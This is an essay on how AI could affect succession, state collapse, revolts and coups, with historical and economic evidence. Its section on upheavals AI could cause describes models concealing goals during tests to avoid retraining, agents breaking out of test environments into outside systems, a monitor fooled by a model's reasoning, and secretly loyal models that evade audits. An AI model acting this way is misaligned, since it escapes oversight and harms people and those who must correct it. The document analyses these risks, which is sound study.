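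Some rulers choose a son to succeed them. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examined 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War. It found that elites accepted a ruler's son where no party had previously chosen a leader, while rulers who had risen through a party mostly had successors from that party. A son can reassure an elite that fears a struggle for power, but he may not share his father's aims or ability.

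An AI could be a much closer copy of the ruler. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate his personality and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. In Jones and Olken's formula, such a successor would have a ρ close to 1, so the ruler's death would change almost nothing. As with the stored minds in *AGI and Lock-in*, people could keep consulting it about new situations, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible.

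AI systems can already imitate some of a person's opinions. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build an AI version of each person. These versions predicted the participants' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Governing is much harder to imitate, because a ruler's most important decisions often concern new situations. The real Stalin might also have changed his mind, and no one could check what he would have thought.

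The larger obstacle is that a dead ruler can't punish anyone who switches off his AI. Three years after Stalin's death, his subordinate Nikita Khrushchev denounced him to a party congress. Khrushchev could also have denounced a machine that spoke for Stalin, or had engineers retrain it and then claimed that Stalin now agreed with him. As long as people run the ministries and carry the weapons, an AI heir needs their support just as a human heir does. An AI adviser built from a dead leader's speeches might still be useful to the elite, who could quote it when it suited them.

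An AI heir could keep a ruler's death from acting as a reset if it also commanded automated forces that nobody else could redirect. The ruler then wouldn't need to live longer, or trust a son or a deputy, to preserve his regime. His aims could also persist after the whole population had been replaced. MacAskill points out that if people can choose the values of the AI systems they build, and eventually those of their own children, a government could raise each new generation to approve of it. New generations would then no longer bring in new views.

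## State collapse and economies that run with few workers

A ruler who lived for centuries, or left a machine to govern in his place, would still need a working state. Tax offices and police stations usually stay open under new leaders after a coup or an election, but they close when a state collapses. The government can no longer raise revenue or keep order across most of its territory, and fortunes that relied on its protection disappear too.

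### How Rome ran out of money

In 439 the Vandals captured Carthage, the capital of Roman North Africa. The region had supplied much of the grain and tax revenue that supported Italy and the western army. Within six years the emperor Valentinian III admitted in a law that he couldn't feed or clothe even the soldiers he already had. Generals fought each other for the remaining revenue, and great landowners used their influence to avoid paying tax.

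A biography of Saint Severinus, written in 511, describes how most garrisons on the Danube broke up once their pay stopped. The soldiers at Batavis, now Passau, stayed and sent a few men to Italy to collect their last wages. Raiders killed the men on the way, and their comrades found out when the river washed up the bodies. Trade also shrank, and in much of the west good pottery and tiled roofs became rare.

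These failures worsened each other, because a smaller army lost more land, and losing land reduced the revenue that paid for the army. Researchers disagree about what usually starts such a spiral.

### Complexity, elites and inequality

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter thinks states collapse because solving problems gets steadily more expensive. A government usually responds to a drought or an invasion by adding something, such as a canal system, a tax office or another frontier army. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) argues that societies become complex by solving problems this way. They deal with the easy problems first, so early additions are worth far more than they cost. Suppose one army stops 90% of raids. A second army of the same size and yearly cost might stop 90% of the rest, or 9% of the original number, and a third only 0.9%.

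A state in this position has few reserves for the next shock, and people in its provinces begin to question what they get for their taxes. *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (Tainter, 1996) concludes that such a system must either find growing supplies of energy or collapse. Fossil fuels have met that need for two centuries, but Tainter warns in an article from Utah State University that this period is ending.

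The sociologist Jack Goldstone puts more weight on conflict among rulers and elites. In *Demographic Structural Theory* (2017), he recalls finding that population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. It hardly grew from about 1450 to 1550 or from 1660 to 1760, when Europe, China and the Ottoman empire had no such upheavals. More people meant higher rents, lower wages and more sons of elite families competing for too few posts. Goldstone argues that the English Crown got into trouble less because it overspent than because its traditional taxes didn't keep up with inflation. The king tried to extract more money from the elite and bypass Parliament, and the elite split.

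Goldstone combined the state's financial distress, competition within the elite and the potential for mass mobilisation into a single Political Stress Indicator. For England it stayed low until the seventeenth century, peaked between 1640 and 1660 and then declined. Peter Turchin, who later developed the theory, multiplies the three:

stress = financial distress × elite competition × mobilisation potential

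If all three double, stress rises eightfold, but if any one is zero, there is no stress. The indicator fits England well, though Goldstone developed it on that case. Most historians rejected the theory when his book appeared in 1991, and Lawrence Stone attacked it as far too broad.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, blames inequality for the collapse of societies. "Goliath" is his name for a society in which some people dominate others through the threat of violence. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that settlements start out fairly equal, become more hierarchical because power tends to bring more power, and then grow unstable. Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of one of his talks, traces every major collapse to rising inequality that had weakened society. Kemp doesn't regard every collapse as a disaster;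 according to the Kirkus Reviews review of his book, he thinks Somalia was better off without its dictatorship.

Inequality alone can't explain when states collapse, since most large premodern states were very unequal, including those that lasted for centuries. Kemp needs to show that inequality rose before collapses and rose less in states that survived, but few ancient societies left good enough records for that.

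Tainter and Kemp disagree most about what would save a state in trouble. In Tainter's theory, even a fair and honest society can collapse if solving its problems takes too many resources, while a new source of energy could rescue an unfair one. Kemp thinks elites block the necessary reforms, so giving them more wealth would make things worse. If AI made a small elite very rich and also made government much cheaper, the state would become stronger according to Tainter's theory and weaker according to Kemp's.

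*State Crisis Theory* (Hartley, 2024) compares five schools of research, including Tainter's and Goldstone's, and finds no outright contradictions between them if we separate crises of scarcity from crises in times of plenty. Crises in times of plenty come with new technology, new sources of income, rising inequality and new elites who challenge the old ones. They can lead to reform, entrenchment or violent breakdown, but the theorists don't generally expect them to end in collapse. An AI boom looks much more like this kind of crisis than one of scarcity. In one theory, though, new technology did cause a collapse. Bronze Age societies traded copper and tin over long distances, and iron may have made those networks redundant and destabilised the societies that depended on them.

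### How revenue could fall while the economy grows

On average, rich countries get about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages. If AI takes over a lot of work, governments could lose this revenue before they find a replacement.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 90 |
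| Tax on wages at 30% | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on profits at 15% | 6 | 13.5 |
| Total tax revenue | 24 | 22.5 |

The economy has grown by 20%, but tax revenue has fallen by 6% just as more people need support. Raising the tax on profits to 20% would bring revenue up to 27, but the owners would resist and could threaten to move their data centres abroad. The English Crown had a similar problem when its old taxes failed to keep up with a changing economy.

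During this period, AI could raise all three parts of Goldstone's indicator. Governments would be short of money, graduates would compete for fewer professional jobs, and falling wages would give other people a reason to protest. AI could therefore make a fiscal crisis more likely before automation made any ruler more secure.

A government that owned the AI companies, or taxed them effectively, might have almost no financial distress. Turchin's formula would then give a stress level near zero, however angry people were. That estimate is probably too optimistic for the ruler, because rival elites could fight over a full treasury.

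### Why strikes work

Strikers have power when their employer can't replace them. In August 1980, strikes spread from the Gdańsk shipyard across Poland, and the communist government agreed to allow an independent trade union. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept most planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work. The strike failed, although it took years to train enough new controllers.

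Partial automation could make a few workers more powerful. If software ran most of a port and 20 mechanics kept its cranes working, those 20 could close it. But a government can afford to pay 20 people very well, so the mechanics would have less need to demand votes or welfare for everyone else. General strikes have often won concessions for the whole population because buying off each group separately would have cost too much. The mechanics would lose their power once machines could repair the cranes.

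### What oil income does for rulers

Oil is the best evidence of what happens when a government's income needs few workers. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews the research and finds strong evidence that oil and gas help dictatorships last. Between 1960 and 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to move to democracy. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. If 3% of countries without oil and 1% of those with it became democracies each year, about 60% and 26% would be democracies after 30 years.

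Ross thinks the difference appeared then because most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Rulers began to receive money that foreign companies had kept. By analogy, AI would do less to entrench a government if the profits went to private or foreign companies that the government had to tax.

The most common explanation is that these rulers rely less on taxpayers and can buy off opponents. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia in which taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while a windfall did not. In surveys from 15 African countries, rising resource income was associated with less tax enforcement and weaker demand for democracy. These studies support the idea that taxes make people more demanding, although monitoring village officials is very different from overthrowing a dictator.

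Oil may also protect rulers from other members of the elite. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, found that higher oil income made a rival group less likely to set up a new dictatorship, but didn't make democratisation less likely. In later work, which Ross cites, they found that high oil wealth did deter democratic transitions after 1980, and suggested that oil-rich rulers spend more on their armies to keep them loyal. If so, a ruler with AI income and human soldiers could prevent many coups by paying the soldiers more.

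Oil doesn't seem to have the same effect everywhere. The political scientist Benjamin Smith argued in 2004 that it helped both democracies and autocracies survive. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he and Waldner now argue that any political curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The smallest of these might never have survived as separate countries without oil, so counting each as an independent case exaggerates oil's effect on regimes. Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

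Ross replied to earlier sceptics that they had studied short-term changes in oil income. A ruler may need several years of high income to build up savings and a system for handing out benefits. This is a good reason to expect lasting AI income to matter more than a brief boom, but it doesn't answer Smith and Waldner's point about the Gulf. Overall, the evidence suggests that income that doesn't depend on workers can strengthen a dictatorship, but its effect on an established democracy is much less clear.

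### Oil states that fell

Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. Ross notes that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. Moderate oil and gas income may therefore not be enough to protect a dictatorship.

The Shah of Iran had an enormous oil income and still fell in 1979. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who observed that the Shah had relied on oil instead of allying himself with any independent social class. When the protests spread, no powerful group had much reason to save him. Iran's oil workers went on strike in late 1978, cutting production from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. Automated wells and refineries would have kept oil income coming in during the strike, but the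 Shah would still have needed soldiers willing to obey him.

Other oil states lost their income or their wars. The 1986 collapse in oil prices deprived the Soviet Union of much of its foreign currency, five years before it broke up. Muammar al-Qaddafi had four decades of oil revenue in Libya, but rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. An AI-funded government could face similar dangers, since competition between AI companies might drive down their profits and foreign enemies could bomb the data centres.

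### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, then uses its profits to lobby for rules that favour more automation. The government comes to depend more on taxes from such companies and less on taxes from workers. Each decision might look reasonable, and no single AI breakthrough would be needed. Even the owners and politicians could eventually lose control if competition forced them to follow whatever their AI systems recommended.

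*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses on the incentives of people who keep control of AI. Today, companies and governments profit from investing in people because educated, healthy workers produce more. Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors with AI would get no such return from schools, wages or welfare, so they would stop paying for them. Consumers wouldn't necessarily have much influence either, since people without an income can't buy anything.

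In both arguments, people lose influence because nobody needs their work, but that loss isn't automatic. Rich democracies spend more on public pensions than on schools, although most pensioners have stopped working. Pensioners vote, and younger people care about their parents and expect to be old themselves. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund. A country that taxed AI companies and shared the proceeds before its citizens lost their economic power might remain a democracy too.

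But pensioners live in countries where workers still pay most of the taxes and human soldiers still guard the government. If a ruler with an automated army cancelled an election, voters would have little left to threaten him with. Norway's example therefore suggests that people need strong institutions before they lose their economic leverage, but we can't use it to predict how long those institutions would last afterwards.

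Another objection is that AI may not produce the kind of income that oil does. A government can control an oilfield because the oil is in one place and rivals can't copy it. If many companies offered similar AI models, prices would fall and much of the benefit would go to their customers. The comparison works better for data centres and chip factories, which are expensive and hard to hide. Unlike oil, an advanced AI system might also have its own aims and resist its owners.

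*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. A crash, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt that progress and give people time to change course. An interruption would matter most if it came while employers still needed workers, because people might struggle to take the work back once employers had closed the training colleges and replaced their staff.

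### How much work AI can replace in 2026

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design, animation and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

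This doesn't mean that AI could replace 41% of workers. The index covers only work that people can do on a computer and deliver as files, so it leaves out manual work and jobs that consist largely of dealing with clients or colleagues. An employer who can't tell good results from bad ones also has to pay somebody to check them all. Power lines, hospitals and prisons still need people on site, and those people could keep their leverage over a government even after AI had taken over much of the finance ministry's work.

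### Unpaid staff and private fortunes

Automation could give a bankrupt government months or years to find new revenue. A clerk or soldier who misses several months' pay may stop coming to work, as most of the Danube garrisons did, but a machine keeps working until it needs power, parts or repairs that the government can't afford. Suppliers could still refuse to send spare parts on credit.

AI could also make complex government cheaper. If software could check every tax return for a tenth of the current cost, many of the added layers of administration that Tainter describes would be worth keeping again. Governments might then spend the savings on more monitoring and more elaborate rules, until the returns declined once more. But AI also increases the demand for energy, because data centres need a lot of electricity.

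If a state collapsed anyway, its richest citizens might lose less than Roman aristocrats did. An owner with robot guards, private power and automated farms could protect an estate without a government. But most large fortunes consist mainly of company shares, which are worthless without courts or other institutions that enforce ownership. Even a well-guarded data centre would need replacement chips. Collapse would therefore still reduce inequality in the near future, but might not if owners had machines that could supply and defend them indefinitely.

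### Chips, electricity and memory

An automated economy could be more resilient than ours. AI could forecast shortages earlier and find substitutes faster. Keeping spare factories would cost less because there would be fewer idle workers to pay. Robots could work through an epidemic, and software could move from a damaged data centre to another within minutes.

But automation concentrates risk. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. If an economy depends on five such inputs, each with an independent 2% annual chance of a long failure, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With two independent suppliers for each input, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Real suppliers are less independent, because one war or earthquake can stop several at once, and identical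 AI systems could fail together.

Companies under competitive pressure tend to cut duplicate suppliers and spare capacity, since they pay for them every year and may never use them. A ruler worried about survival has more reason to keep reserves than a company, so the resilience of an automated economy depends partly on who plans it.

The memory shortage of 2026 shows that supply can respond slowly even when demand is very high. In a December report by Android Authority, the research firm IDC estimated that supply agreements and committed AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity. It expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%. It forecast that sales of phones under $200 would drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

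New memory factories have been slow to appear despite high prices and advanced AI. This counts against the claim that present-day automated economies can repair themselves quickly. But the memory shortage hurt buyers of cheap phones most, while AI companies had secured their supplies in advance. In an emergency, a government could likewise secure supplies for its own machines and let its citizens bear the shortage.

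On 28 April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Trains stopped, card payments failed and many phones lost their connection, but engineers had restored nearly all supply by the next morning. Both states survived easily, but a longer failure could be far more dangerous, especially if it destroyed large transformers, which can take years to replace. A highly automated country would also have fewer people who knew how to distribute food or run a railway by hand.

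### Why a financial crash is not a state collapse

The AI boom depends heavily on borrowed money. In late November 2026, Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Such financing makes it harder to know who would lose money if a large borrower failed.

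A financial crash destroys the value of companies' shares and debt but leaves their buildings and machines intact. After the dot-com boom ended in 2000, many telecoms companies went bankrupt, and new owners later used their cables. Bankrupt AI companies would likewise leave data centres that others could buy cheaply. A crash might ruin some very rich people and slow automation for several years without reversing it.

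States also usually survive crashes. Greece lost about a quarter of its output after 2008 and changed its government several times, but it kept collecting taxes and paying its police. A crash threatens the state when the government can no longer borrow or raise enough revenue, especially if the elite is already divided. In August 1788 the French Crown ran out of money and suspended some payments. It had to call the Estates General, an assembly last held in 1614, and within a year France was in revolution. In *Professor Goldstone* (European Center for Populism Studies), Goldstone again names rising government debt as a recurring pressure behind revolutions.

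As of December 2026, AI preserves state collapse as a possible reset, because governments still depend on taxed wages and human staff. A badly managed transition to an economy with few workers could make fiscal crises more common. Once machines can do nearly all the work, a government that controls the income they produce could survive strikes, tax revolts and unpaid officials. AI would then probably suppress the slow kind of collapse that ended Roman rule in the west. A sudden and lasting loss of chips or electricity could still bring that government down.

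## Upheavals that AI itself could cause

A government that no longer needs workers, soldiers or taxpayers still relies on its machines and whoever builds them. AI could therefore cause upheavals with no close historical precedent. AI systems could escape human control and take over, a few insiders could use them to seize a country, or an automated army could stop working all at once. AI could also cause more familiar upheavals by putting many people out of work or making a company stronger than its government.

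Some of these upheavals would leave the winners open to later challenge, as coups and revolutions always have. Others would overturn the present order and then prevent any further reset. In the long run this difference matters more than how often upheavals happen. If a share c of upheavals is permanent, the average number of reversible ones before the first permanent one is

(1 − c)/c

If each upheaval had a 10% chance (c) of being permanent, an average of nine temporary ones would occur before the first permanent one. Cutting c to 1% would raise that average to 99. A permanent upheaval eventually occurs unless c falls to zero or the upheavals stop.

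### Takeover by misaligned AI

In the usual account of an AI takeover, developers train a system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. It behaves well in tests because misbehaving would get it retrained. Companies and governments then give copies of it control over software, money, research and weapons. Once the copies are likely to succeed, they act together to disable the people and systems that could switch them off.

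For this to work, the system would have to keep the same goal for a long time, hide it and coordinate across many copies. It would also have to keep its data centres supplied with electricity, repairs and new chips without relying on people. If it seized power before robots could supply these, it would have to pay, persuade or threaten human workers, who could refuse.

The best evidence about present models comes from tests that went wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

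In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped when it realised its targets were real, but continued in most reruns.

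Anthropic blames the incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness. Each involved a single copy of a model working on the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other copies, evade oversight or pursue a further goal. Several conditions for a takeover were therefore missing. The safeguards are less reassuring, because Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. When researchers tried one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor missed the problem because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. In a reconstruction of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

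OpenAI had similar trouble in July, when its models got past the controls isolating them during internal hacking tests and broke into parts of the company's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). An alarm had gone off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

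The pause shows that OpenAI could still notice a misbehaving model and stop it. That model was not hiding from the monitors with copies already running elsewhere, so the episode is little evidence of whether OpenAI could stop one that was. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in Prospect, thinks that current AIs sometimes lie knowingly, against their instructions, but lying about a task falls far short of keeping up a plan across thousands of copies. The 2026 incidents are strong evidence that models can do real damage while pursuing an assigned task, but only weak evidence about whether later models would try to take over.

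### Secretly loyal systems

People could also plant a hidden goal on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a chief executive who replaces his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model does the same to its successor. Eventually an army buys robots that run on a later model in this line. The army tests them carefully and finds nothing wrong, because the tampering happened several generations earlier and the robots behave well until he gives the order.

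With the AI of 2025, secretly making a leading model loyal to one person would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Automating AI research would remove many of those colleagues. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an early experiment that used training data to give small models a narrow loyalty to one politician. Questioning the models mostly failed to reveal the loyalty, but checks of the training data could catch it. The loyalty affected only what the models told certain users, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could hide a plan for a coup in a leading model. But it suggests that outside auditors need to see the training data, which an executive plotting a coup would have strong reasons to withhold.

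Repeated audits could help a lot. If an audit of each of five generations had an independent 20% chance of exposing the loyalty, the loyalty would survive all five about a third of the time. At 50% per audit, it would survive about 3% of the time. In practice, the audits might share a blind spot, especially if the company's own compromised AI ran them.

### Exclusive access to the strongest models

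A small group with much better AI than everyone else might not need hidden loyalties. It could use that AI to plan a seizure of power, hack military systems or design weapons in secret. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that future systems could do at least a month of human thinking in a day. At a month per day, a six-month lead would allow 15 years' worth of human thinking, although building weapons would still take time.

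Access to the best AI models could narrow. Rising costs may leave only one or two companies developing them, or a government may merge the companies' efforts into a single project. Inside a company, fewer staff would need the best model once AI did the research, and executives could demand access without the usual restrictions or monitoring.

Safety measures can narrow access too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model with "critical" hacking ability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it worked to meet safety standards. Delaying a dangerous model makes sense, but during the delay only the developer and those it chooses have it. Giving several independent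 bodies early access would reduce this advantage. OpenAI proposes something similar for cyber defenders, who it thinks have a brief lead over attackers.

Today, a group with exclusive hacking ability could disable weapons and communications but couldn't use them to police a country. The group would be far more dangerous if the army already had many autonomous weapons, because it could take over some of them and disable the rest.

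### When every copy fails at once

A common-mode failure happens when many copies of the same system fail together for the same reason. Suppose a government runs its army, police and tax offices on one AI model and dismisses most of the people who used to do the work. A faulty update or an attack then stops every copy. If the failure lasts long enough, the government has too few people to send against a rival faction or a crowd.

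Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate this danger. Let p be each system's yearly chance of failing, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting every copy. The chance that all the systems fail together in a given year is then roughly

βp

If p is 1% and β is 10%, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. Ten fully independent systems would almost never all fail in the same year. Adding more copies of the same model doesn't reduce this risk, because the shared flaw disables them too.

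Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A state that had dismissed its technicians would take longer to recover.

AI agents that talk to each other might also spread a failure. 北京商报 describes OpenAI research on malicious instructions that pass from one agent to the next like a computer worm. OpenAI produced these instructions only in simulations and saw no effect outside the simulations. No army or national administration yet depends on a single model as this scenario requires, and a cautious ruler would use several models and keep some human staff.

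### Displaced workers and surplus graduates

Job losses could cause unrest long before machines can run an army. Peter Turchin argues in *End Times* (2023) that poverty alone seldom brings down a state, and that the danger grows when many more people expect high positions than a society can offer them. Some of those who miss out become a "counter-elite" and lead a discontented public against the order that excluded them. Hong Xiuquan had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations before he led the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which killed at least 20 million people.

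A modest loss of jobs can greatly increase this surplus of graduates. If 1,200 graduates compete for 1,000 suitable posts, 200 miss out. If AI then removes a fifth of the posts, that number doubles to 400.

Turchin predicted in 2010 that political instability in the United States would grow over the following decade, and the riots of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 seem to confirm his prediction. But one forecast is a weak test, and the constitution survived. Graduates who lose a good job may also just want another job rather than political power.

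American figures show little sign of mass displacement so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend.

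Layoff figures don't include graduates whom companies never hire. Students appear to have noticed the risk of not being hired, since undergraduate enrolment in American computing courses fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard. Fewer computing graduates would shrink the surplus in that profession, but students who choose another field instead may add to a surplus there.

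### Companies and governments

Power could also shift suddenly between AI companies and governments. A company would gain power if the state came to rely on systems that nobody else could supply or understand. A government could gain it by taking over a leading company.

The English East India Company is the best-known precedent for a company with the powers of a state. It won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century its army had around 200,000 men. Parliament was still able to abolish its rule in 1858, after a rebellion in India, because the company depended on Britain for its charter and legal existence. AI companies likewise depend on governments for courts, permits and protection, and would be much harder to control if they stopped needing these.

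Governments seem to have the upper hand for now. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, according to EconoTimes. But officials sometimes rely on companies to tell them what has happened. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned federal agencies after its agents exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. The agents apparently exposed no confidential information. OpenAI then chose to pause training, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

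A government takeover might not spread power more widely. If officials merged the leading AI companies into one national project, whoever ran it could have exclusive access to the strongest AI for years.

### Which upheavals would prevent later ones

None of these upheavals has yet overturned a government. If they do happen, how permanent they are will depend mostly on whether the winners still need people and whether they face serious rivals.

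| Upheaval | Power stays open to challenge if | Later resets stop if |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | The AI needs people for electricity, repairs and chips | Robots do that work and no rival can resist |
| AI-enabled coup | The new ruler needs human helpers or has strong foreign rivals | The ruler controls the leading AI and a fully automated army |
| Common-mode failure | The machines stop and nobody gains control of them | An attacker caused the failure and takes them over |
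| Unrest from displacement | The next government still needs workers and soldiers | The next government automates its forces |
| Shift between companies and governments | Several AI developers and independent courts remain | One body controls both the leading AI and the armed forces |

Of the upheavals AI could cause, a takeover by advanced AI would be the closest to permanent. Several AI systems with different goals might keep fighting each other, so resets could continue among them, but people would have no obvious way to regain power.

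AI-enabled coups are harder to classify. After an ordinary coup, the soldiers who helped the new ruler can remove him too, as in Madagascar. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a ruler with loyal AI could replace even his closest allies. He would have little to fear at home, but a small country that bought its AI abroad would still depend on its supplier and could be invaded. A coup in the country with the strongest AI would be much more dangerous, because its leader might come to dominate the rest of the world.

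Common-mode failure, in which many AI systems fail at once because they share a flaw, could happen without anyone planning it. The flaw might be one that nobody had thought to test for. Such a failure could bring down a government that had nothing to fear from popular uprisings or military coups. It is the best candidate for a reset that could still happen after AI had suppressed most of the old ones.

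Unrest also leaves the outcome open at first, but it could lead to something more permanent if mass protests over lost jobs frightened a government into automating its police. Revolutionaries who won would inherit the automated police and might keep them.

### Slow diffusion and institutions that adapt

Many of these scenarios assume that society changes almost as fast as AI improves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation, as clinical trials do for new drugs. They see institutions as a source of stability if governments reform them. They also want much more work on resilience, so that society can absorb failures that better-behaved AI models would not prevent.

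They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he takes seriously the possibility that AI could start to improve itself and break the pattern.

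Armies and government offices might be especially slow to change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes could be dangerous. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AGI would not produce a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a ruler would always need some officials who could refuse his orders.

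Slow change would do less harm to people who already have jobs. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. An occupation that lost a fifth of its jobs over 20 years would shrink by about 1% a year, so retirements would cover the loss and employers wouldn't need to dismiss anyone. If the same jobs disappeared in two years, retirements would cover only about a quarter of the loss.

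Newcomers would do worse because, in the slow case, employers would fill only about 1.5% of posts each year instead of 2.5%, leaving 40% fewer openings for graduates. Slow diffusion could therefore prevent a sudden wave of unemployment but still produce the frustrated graduates that worry Turchin.

The sceptical case is weaker against exclusive access, because a developer can use a new model long before anyone else adopts it. Slow adoption elsewhere would widen the developer's lead, but it would also leave fewer autonomous weapons to hijack. The developer could therefore do great damage but would struggle to hold a country without human help.

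War may be the main exception to slow diffusion. Ukraine greatly expanded its use of ground robots within months because its army was short of soldiers and couldn't wait. An army facing defeat has the strongest reason to deploy machines before anyone has checked them properly for shared flaws or hidden loyalties.

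## Whether losing the resets would be good or bad

If AI ended conquest, coups and revolutions, it would prevent an enormous amount of killing. It could also leave people stuck with whichever rulers and owners held power when the resets stopped. Which of these matters more depends on how bad the surviving order is, what would have replaced it, and whether people could still change it peacefully.

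### Reasons to welcome the loss

The Second World War killed at least 60 million people. Several million died in the civil war after the Russian Revolution, mostly from hunger and disease, and Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed perhaps 30 million. Most of the dead were neither rich nor powerful. The Black Death raised wages only for the workers who survived it.

The survivors' gains often didn't last. Wages rose after plagues but later fell back, and taxes on the rich fell back after wars. New rulers weren't reliably better than the old ones, and most autocracies that fell after 1945 were followed by new autocracies.

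Future resets could be much worse than past ones. A war fought with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens might leave very few people, or none, to enjoy a more equal society. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that AI could speed up the technological and social changes that lead to wars and shifts of power. If these changes came ten times as fast, a country that could have expected a major war every 50 years could expect one every five. People who wanted to live out their lives in peace would then need a far more stable world than ours.

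Resets also destroy good institutions. In 1973 Chile's army overthrew an elected government, and the dictatorship that followed lasted until 1990. Machines that could keep a dictator in power could also protect a democracy from a coup like that. People might also want to make some basic human rights permanent. A free society that stays open to every kind of upheaval might eventually suffer one it can't undo. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold for good.

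### Levelling without violence

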